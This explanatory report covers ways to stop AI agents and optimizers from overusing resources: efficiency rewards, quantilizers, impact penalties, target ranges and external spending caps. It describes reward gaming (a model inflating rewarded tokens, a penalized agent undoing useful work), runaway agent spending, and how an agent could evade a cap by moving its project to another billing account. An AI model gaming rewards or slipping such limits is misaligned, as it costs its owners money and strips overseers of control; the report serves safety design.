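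An agent can minimize a simple penalty on tool calls by making none, even when calls would help. One model that Ye and colleagues trained with a conventional efficiency reward moved towards this behavior. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can teach agents to avoid tools before they have learned when tools help.

Ye and colleagues instead estimate in advance how many calls each task needs and multiply the value of the result by

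1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − u))

where *u* is the agent's use as a multiple of that budget, and γ sets how steeply the price rises. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, so the multiplier stays between 0.5 and 1.5. Repeated calls count twice. Missing evidence also counts as use, so an agent that makes no calls pays as much as one that spends its whole budget and finds everything. A correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, however many calls it takes.

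Models of three sizes were trained, each with a low-effort and a high-effort setting. On GAIA, five of the six combinations succeeded more often than the original model while making fewer calls, and the sixth matched the original's success rate with 58.6% fewer calls. On four other tests, the middle-sized model made fewer calls but succeeded less often.

The curve flattens out, so it does little to deter runaway spending. If γ is 1, an agent that has used four times its budget will lose less than 0.003 points no matter how many more calls it makes. This didn't matter in the experiment because a separate rule limited each task to 20 calls.

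Telling a model about prices is less reliable than training it with them. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), models were told what calls cost and how much of their budget remained, but didn't reliably make fewer calls as the cost rose.

Developers can also reward consumption by accident. *ATLAS* (2026) rewarded a model for using certain special tokens. Without a penalty for overuse, the model produced up to 18.7 of them per answer because this increased its reward. The model Kimi received a bonus in training for dividing work among parallel agents, which could have encouraged it to start too many. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), its developers gradually reduced the bonus to zero, so by the end of training the reward depended only on the task's result.

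### Quantilizers

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the *quantilizer*, a design by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor that doesn't need a list of resources. It starts with a trusted set of ordinary actions, such as the plans that experienced dispatchers might write, and a probability for each. It ranks the actions by how well they meet the objective, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random, weighted by their original probabilities.

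Let D(a) be the ordinary probability of action *a* and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The actions it keeps have a total ordinary probability of *q*, so dividing each one by *q* makes them add up to 1. For every action, then,

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

If action *a* does an amount of harm h(a), which is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a)

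The sum on the right is the expected harm of an ordinary action. When *q* is 0.1, a quantilizer does at most 10 times as much harm on average as the dispatchers would, and when it is 0.01, at most 100 times.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the dispatchers' plans empties the town's only filling station and does $1 million of harm, so that their plans do $100 of harm on average. If emptying the station also gives the quickest deliveries, a maximizer would choose such a plan every time. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 would choose one once in 100 times, which raises the average harm to $10,000.

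The same bound applies to diesel use. If the dispatchers burn an average of 200 litres a day, the quantilizer burns an average of at most 20,000. It would come near that figure only if the dispatchers occasionally burned enormous amounts. A plan that no dispatcher would ever write, such as buying an oil refinery, also has zero probability under the quantilizer.

Best-of-*n*, the method in Gao and colleagues' experiments, has a similar guarantee. An action's chance of appearing among *n* random draws is at most *n* times its chance of appearing in one, so picking the best of 100 also multiplies expected harm by at most 100. Regularization towards a base policy doesn't limit how much more likely an individual action can become. In the example of heavy-tailed errors, a rare answer became 100 million times as common while the penalty stayed very small.

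### Ten days in a row

MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The bound on harm still holds for the total if harm adds up from day to day, but it can fail badly when harm comes from a combination of actions.

Suppose the filling station runs dry only after very large orders on ten days in a row, and the dispatchers place such an order on a random 1% of days. The chance that they place one on each of ten given days is about 1 in 10²⁰. If large orders always give the quickest deliveries, they make up the entire top 1%, and a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 places one every day. The station runs dry on the tenth day, even though the quantilizer stayed within its limit each day.

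The company could have the quantilizer choose whole ten-day plans instead. The chance of ten large orders would then be at most one in 10¹⁸, which is 100 times the chance that the dispatchers would place them. But the company would need trustworthy probabilities for ten-day plans, and the planner would lose most of the benefit of choosing well each day.

Choosing the trusted set is hard even for one day. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of them rotten, and asks where a trusted heap would come from. It also warns that lowering *q* can seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

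The guarantee also requires that effects missing from the objective never make a plan much better than it looks. Suppose half the dispatchers' plans do $1,000 of unrecorded harm and the other half do $1,000 of unrecorded good. The average unrecorded effect is zero, but a quantilizer might choose only from the harmful half. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if unrecorded effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying the ordinary actions exactly gives any guarantee.

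Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, including a pinball game that players could exploit by trapping the ball. The quantilizers got better true scores than the full optimizers in all three. They clearly beat plain imitation in one task and did somewhat worse in the other two. Training a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply in a discussion on Forethought's site.

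### Impact penalties

An impact penalty tries to cover everything that a price list would miss. The optimizer's score becomes

R − λ × d(world, baseline)

where R is the original reward, the *baseline* is a world for comparison, *d* measures how far the actual world is from it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers developed the best-known versions between 2018 and 2020 and tested them in small simulated worlds.

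*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a measure called *relative reachability*. It measures the fraction of possible world states that the agent has put out of reach. Suppose a room contains three vases, each either whole or broken, which makes eight possible arrangements. While all the vases are whole, the agent can reach all eight. Breaking one vase leaves four within reach, for a penalty of 1/2, and breaking all three leaves only one, for a penalty of 7/8. A cruder penalty based only on whether the agent could restore the room would treat one broken vase and three as equally bad.

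*Attainable utility preservation* measures changes in what the agent could achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random. For each action, they add up

|Q₁(action) − Q₁(nothing)| + |Q₂(action) − Q₂(nothing)| + …

where Q₁ is the best score the agent could then expect on the first extra goal. Gains count as well as losses. A planner that bought the filling station would be better placed to achieve many goals, so this penalty discourages stockpiling. Relative reachability counts only losses and might not.

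The choice of baseline creates incentives of its own:

| Baseline | What it compares the world with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back |
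| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | While driving on a winding road, the agent can spill coffee without penalty, because doing nothing would have crashed the car |

The vase example shows how a penalty can give an agent a reason to undo useful work. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. The reward for saving the vase comes only once, so the agent can then do better by letting it break. The stepwise baseline avoids this by penalizing each action only once, but it can also remove the agent's reason to clean up after itself, such as by closing a door it had to open.

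### What the tests found

In Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, both measures worked well with the stepwise baseline. Turner and colleagues found that five random extra goals were enough to prevent side effects in one of their own grid worlds. They also found that the agent never finished its task when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the game and made the extra goals unachievable, so the agent's total reward for finishing was 1 − λ, which was negative.

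In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife, a much larger game with patterns of living cells that the agent could damage. Across four tasks, an agent with the attainable utility preservation penalty caused between 28% and about 75% of the side effects caused by an agent without it. The penalized agent earned more reward than the other agent in two tasks, about the same in one and less in another. When the researchers made the penalty strong enough, the agent stopped moving.

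A penalty on all change also discourages good changes. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of its waste. It might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. The penalty would also discourage it from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a free way to do so. Adjusting λ, the strength of the penalty, may not help, because a small reduction can take the plant straight from idle to releasing toxic waste.

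Researchers have recently begun to apply these ideas to language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted attainable utility preservation for agents playing text games, and substantially reduced ethical violations while largely preserving the agents' scores. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) penalized agents for favours that harmed an absent team. The rate of harm in cases designed as traps fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours granted overall also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that most work on language-model agents has evaluated them for side effects instead of training them to avoid causing any.

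### Target ranges

Living things rarely need as much of something as possible. A body keeps its temperature, water and blood sugar within limits, a process called *homeostasis*, and too much water can kill as surely as too little. An objective can imitate this by penalizing distance from a target in either direction:

−(x₁ − t₁)² − (x₂ − t₂)²

Here x₁ is a level the optimizer controls and t₁ is its target. Overshooting now lowers the score, so the optimizer has no reason to push a level past its target. Squaring also favours balance, since missing two targets by 10 each loses 200 points, while missing one by 20 and hitting the other exactly loses 400.

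An exact target still gives the optimizer a reason to spend resources on precision, as Armstrong's widget example showed. A target range weakens that reason. Suppose a reservoir should hold between 40 and 60 units, and its daily level varies around 50 on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The level leaves the range about once in 1.7 million days. A second reservoir could prevent only those rare failures, so it wouldn't be worth building if its daily cost were even a millionth of the cost of a failure. But if the standard deviation were 10, the level would leave the range on almost a third of days, and the optimizer would have good reason to build the second reservoir.

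A range limits the level that the optimizer maintains but not the resources used to maintain that level. A heating system can keep a house between 20 and 22°C with every window open, and a factory can keep its reservoir half full by draining the town's well. To limit consumption, designers need to set a range for how much of the resource the optimizer uses.

Some developers train language models with a one-sided version, which penalizes only use above a budget. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) subtracts

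α × max(0, n − B) / B

where *n* is the number of tool calls, *B* is the budget and α sets the strength of the penalty. An agent with a budget of 5 loses nothing for 5 calls and 0.6α for 8. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) uses a soft budget for reasoning tokens. Without a penalty, about a third of the model's reasoning was still unfinished at a limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with about a tenth under a budget of 3,072. A budget of 512 was too strict and lowered accuracy on paired questions to 52.9%, compared with 61.7% without a penalty.

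The evidence for two-sided targets is less encouraging. The rewards in *BioBlue* penalized overshooting, but the models often overshot anyway, so an objective with a good stopping point helps only if the agent follows it.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What people must specify | Performance lost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource prices | Every resource that matters, and its price | Little at a good price, a lot if the price is too high | Training of recent language models |
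| Quantilizer | A trusted set of actions and the fraction *q* | The benefits of unusual plans, including good ones | A proof, and tests in three simulated tasks |
| Impact penalty | A baseline, a measure of change and a weight | Useful changes, or all activity if the weight is too high | Small simulated worlds, and a few tests with language models |
| Target range | A range for everything that matters | Any benefit from going beyond the range | One-sided budgets in training, and failures with two-sided targets |

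An optimizer can also create or hire another one, which may not have the same stopping point. *Embedded Agency* observes that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds a new agent. MIRI suggests that the trusted set could prevent this if delegating to a maximizer counts as bizarre. That would be difficult for a delivery company whose dispatchers use route-planning software every morning, because running a maximizer would be an ordinary action for them.

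## Do budgets and hard limits outside the agent work?

A limit outside the agent can work even when the agent doesn't follow its objective, as the models in *BioBlue* often didn't. A daily fuel allowance, for example, stops the delivery planner whatever it is trying to maximize. People can build such limits for an AI agent into the software that runs it or the account that pays for it.

### What each limit catches

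CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Budget Caps* (2026), a guide for developers, recommends four limits: one on steps and time, one on repeated calls, one on the use of each tool, and a spending cap at the provider. It recommends using them together because they deal with different failures. Agents that start other agents also need a shared budget.

| Limit | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
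| Steps and time | An agent that never decides it has finished | A few very expensive steps |
| Repeated calls | The same call, with the same inputs, over and over | Ten different useless searches |
| Calls to each tool | Heavy use of one expensive tool | Waste spread across many tools |
| Shared budget | Helpers that overspend together while each stays within its own limit | Spending that the budget doesn't count |
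| Account spending cap | Further use of the services it covers | Waste below the cap, and services outside it |

The right limit depends on the job. The guide's sample code stops an agent after 40 steps or 120 seconds, but the average attempt at the biology tasks in *BixBench3* took 6.8 hours. The step count must also carry over when the software restarts the agent. In the Codex case, a counter that returned to zero at each restart might never have reached its limit.

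A check for repeated calls would have stopped the accounting agent early if it had sent the same inputs each time, but not if it had varied them slightly. Such a check can also block useful repetition, such as asking whether a long simulation has finished. Bertram (2026), in *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget*, recommends giving each tool a *circuit breaker* that cuts off access after repeated failures. A breaker that counts failures regardless of inputs would also catch the varied attempts.

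### Reserving money before spending it

A shared budget can fail if agents spend at the same time. Suppose $5 remains, and 781 agents check the balance at the same moment before making calls that cost $1 each. Every agent finds enough money for its own call, and together they spend $781. The software can prevent this by reserving $1 before each call starts. Five calls then go ahead and the other agents wait. If a call's cost can vary, the software must reserve the most it could cost and return whatever is left.

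Bartak (2026), in *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?*, describes a small test in which a one-cent ceiling stopped two runs only after they had spent an estimated 48 cents and 40 cents. The protocol described the ceiling as a reservation, but according to the records it took effect only after spending had passed it. One cent was probably less than the cost of a single step, so the percentage overshoot is unusually large. With a $100 ceiling and steps of the same size, the same fault might cost less than a dollar, though it would cost far more if hundreds of agents shared the ceiling.

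### An alert that arrives too late

An *alert* notifies a person of spending, while a *hard limit* blocks further requests. The difference matters most when an agent spends quickly and billing data arrive slowly.

Suppose an agent spends $50,000 an hour, billing data arrive an hour late, and the owner has set an alert at $1,000. The agent passes $1,000 after 72 seconds. The alert goes out an hour later, when the agent has spent $51,000. If the owner takes another half hour to read the email and stop the agent, the total is $76,000. Setting the alert at $100 instead would save only $900.

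A prepaid balance of $1,000 stops the agent near $1,000 if the provider updates the balance as the agent works. Each minute of delay in updating it adds about $830 to the bill. A hard limit that relied on the hour-late billing data would stop the agent at $51,000 at best, so fast measurement matters as much as automatic stopping.

According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear in billing reports, so Google enforces its caps on some services using faster estimates based on list prices. It still warns that enforcement isn't instantaneous and advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they can afford.

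Prepayment can also be slow to stop spending. In *How to set organization usage limits?*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user warned that a prepaid balance could go negative for hours before the service stopped. This is one person's report, from a time when OpenAI didn't let customers set hard limits. But at $50,000 an hour, such a delay would remove most of the benefit of paying in advance.

### Which providers' limits stop the work?

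The major providers now offer both alerts and hard limits, sometimes under similar names:

| Control | What happens at the chosen amount |
|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | OpenAI sends a notification, and requests continue |
| OpenAI hard spend limit | Requests fail until the next month or until someone raises or removes the limit |
| Anthropic prepaid credits | Requests stop when the credits run out |
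| Anthropic auto-reload | Anthropic charges the customer for more credits, and requests continue |
| Google Cloud alerts-only budget | Google sends a notification, and the service continues |
| Google Cloud spend cap | The service pauses until the next month or until someone lifts the cap |
| Amazon (AWS) project spend limit | The project pauses for the rest of the month |

OpenAI's *Spend limits* notes that spending can slightly exceed a hard limit while the change takes effect. Anthropic also lets organizations set monthly limits. According to Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026), Anthropic refuses requests beyond the limit with an error message that gives the date when access will resume.

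These controls have changed over time. In *Project limits not being respected*, another discussion on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that project limits no longer stopped requests and only sent notifications. The customer said OpenAI's support staff had confirmed this and acknowledged that the documentation was wrong. OpenAI now offers hard limits again, but a customer who had relied on the old description might have discovered the change from a bill. A company can find out sooner by setting a very low limit on a test project and checking whether requests fail when they exceed it.

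A cap may also leave out the most expensive resource. Each Google Cloud cap covers one service in one project, and only four services are eligible. Rented computers and storage keep running, so such a cap wouldn't have stopped the charges for servers like the DN42 agent's. Even for an eligible service, requests already in progress run to completion, and the customer pays for any overshoot. AWS, which billed the DN42 agent's operator, announced its project limit in September 2026, four months after the incident. Willison (*We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, 2026) notes that AWS was at first releasing it to a limited number of customers.

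### The account that refilled itself

A prepaid balance stops an agent only if nothing refills it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, reports that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, found that a weekend of coding had cost $1,000. He had set his account to buy another $1,000 of tokens whenever the balance ran out.

Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*, points out that automatic refilling removes the empty balance that would otherwise stop the agent. If the agent spent $50,000 an hour, such an account would charge the owner's card every 72 seconds until the bank or the provider refused.

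Churchill treats the case as an unwatched loop. But in Lichtenberg's account, Jenkins was working on the project from his phone, and he blamed some of the waste on conversations in which he kept approving the agent's suggestions until the result was nothing like what he wanted. The case clearly shows the effect of a refill, but it is weak evidence of an agent running away on its own.

An automatic refill is safe enough if a monthly cap limits the total. Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* explains how customers choose the balance that triggers a purchase and the balance to restore. Anthropic lists a monthly spending cap as a separate setting for people who buy extra use on top of a subscription. Someone who turned on $1,000 refills with a $3,000 monthly cap could lose $3,000 to a loop in a month. Anthropic doesn't refund purchases, so they couldn't get the money back.

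### OWASP's advice on unbounded consumption

OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes *unbounded consumption* in its latest list of the ten most critical risks for applications built on language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines this as an application allowing excessive and uncontrolled use of a model, which lets attackers disrupt the service, run up its costs or copy the model.

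Unbounded consumption rose from tenth place in OWASP's 2025 list of LLM risks to sixth in 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the new entry's warning that attackers can cause very expensive computation "at negligible cost to themselves". The entry recommends spending caps, limits that account for tokens, and circuit breakers for agents, because counting requests is no longer enough.

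A limit of 60 requests a minute allows 30,000 tokens a minute if each request produces a 500-token answer, but 60 million if each request starts an agent that uses a million tokens. Eilon Cohen, a security researcher quoted by ReversingLabs, says one request can lead to dozens or hundreds of operations. He recommends budgets for each user and session, as well as limits on steps and tool calls.

The entry is mainly about attackers, and its ranking was based three-quarters on practitioners' votes and one-quarter on recorded incidents. The higher ranking therefore isn't evidence that agents are increasingly overusing resources on their own. But Cohen observes that an agent caught in a loop can exhaust a budget just as an attacker can. A spending cap works the same way in both cases because it doesn't depend on the reason for the spending.

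### What a hard stop can break

If an accounting agent is moving $10,000 between two ledgers and reaches its spending limit after subtracting the money from the first, $10,000 is missing from the records until someone repairs them. A single database can prevent this by grouping both changes into a *transaction*, which either happens completely or not at all. This is much harder when the steps involve different companies, such as when an agent cancels one hotel booking before making another.

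Stopping an agent can also waste the work it has done. If an agent reaches its limit after spending $90 on a $100 job and hasn't saved its progress, finishing the job will cost $190 in total. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the previous edition's entry, recommends that overloaded systems keep some functions working instead of failing completely. A developer could similarly stop the agent from starting new work once it has spent 80% of its budget, and reserve the rest for saving results and completing unfinished changes.

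A limit shared by many projects can stop work unrelated to the problem. OpenAI's organization-wide limit covers every project, so one looping agent could shut down a company's customer service until the next month or until someone raised the limit. Setting a separate limit for each project reduces the damage.

Willison acknowledges that businesses don't want their services to return errors, but he expects most would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. He wants hard caps to be the default, with a clear option to remove them. The hospital waiting for a donor kidney might reasonably remove its cap.

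### The pressure to raise the limit

Sometimes people are right to raise a limit. Suppose that out of 1,000 jobs, 950 finish for under $20, 40 need up to $60, and 10 would loop forever. A $20 limit stops 50 jobs, 40 of which would have finished. Raising it to $60 costs at most another $2,000 and lets those 40 finish, which is justified if each is worth more than $50. If the limit is raised again to $600, no more jobs finish and the loops waste another $5,400.

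Whoever reviews a request for a higher limit usually can't tell which kind of job has stopped. Anthropic offers large customers a queue where they can review employees' requests, with information to help them decide. A manager can use the queue to ask what the money has produced, but a busy one may approve everything. Jenkins says he has no limit himself, though many of his staff do and need approval to exceed theirs.

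Lifting a limit can also remove more protection than people intend. If someone lifts a Google Cloud cap, it won't take effect again that month unless they also increase the amount. A manager who lifted a $1,000 cap to finish a $50 job could leave the service without any cap for weeks. If nobody lifts the cap, Google restarts the service the next month, and an unfixed loop may start running again under the new month's cap.

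A limit constrains an agent only if the agent can't change it. Google requires special permissions to edit a cap, and the agent's account shouldn't have them. An agent could also get around a cap by moving its project to a different billing account, which deletes the project's caps and restarts any paused service. An agent stuck in a loop is unlikely to find this, but an optimizer that searches widely for ways to continue might. External limits therefore protect much better against an agent that fails to stop than against a capable maximizer with broad permissions.

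### Harm that costs almost nothing

Suppose an agent controls an electric well pump, and its owner limits it to $1,000 of electricity. A pump that is 50% efficient uses about 0.16 kilowatt-hours to raise a cubic metre of water by 30 metres. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the budget pays for pumping about 60,000 cubic metres, or 24 Olympic swimming pools. The agent could dry out the neighbours' wells without exceeding its limit, because the water itself has no price.

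Lowering the limit to $100 would reduce the harm here, because pumping more water always takes more electricity. Other harms barely depend on the budget. For example, deleting a customer database may take one call that costs less than a cent. The accounting agent's bill didn't include the disruption to live transactions. A spending cap might have limited that disruption by ending the loop sooner, but even a very low cap would have allowed a few damaging changes.

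Protecting things that have no price requires direct limits on them. The pump could have a meter that closes a valve after 500 cubic metres, and the accounting agent could be allowed to propose changes but not make them. OWASP's list treats excessive permissions as a separate risk, *excessive agency*, which it ranks third. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP advises giving agents as few tools and permissions as possible, and making each tool do as little as possible.

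Permissions have an advantage over penalties in an agent's objective. People can list what the agent may touch and block everything else, without having to think of every database it might delete. But a permitted action can still have effects that nobody considered. Someone who lets an agent pump 500 cubic metres of water a day may not know that the neighbours' wells draw on the same groundwater.
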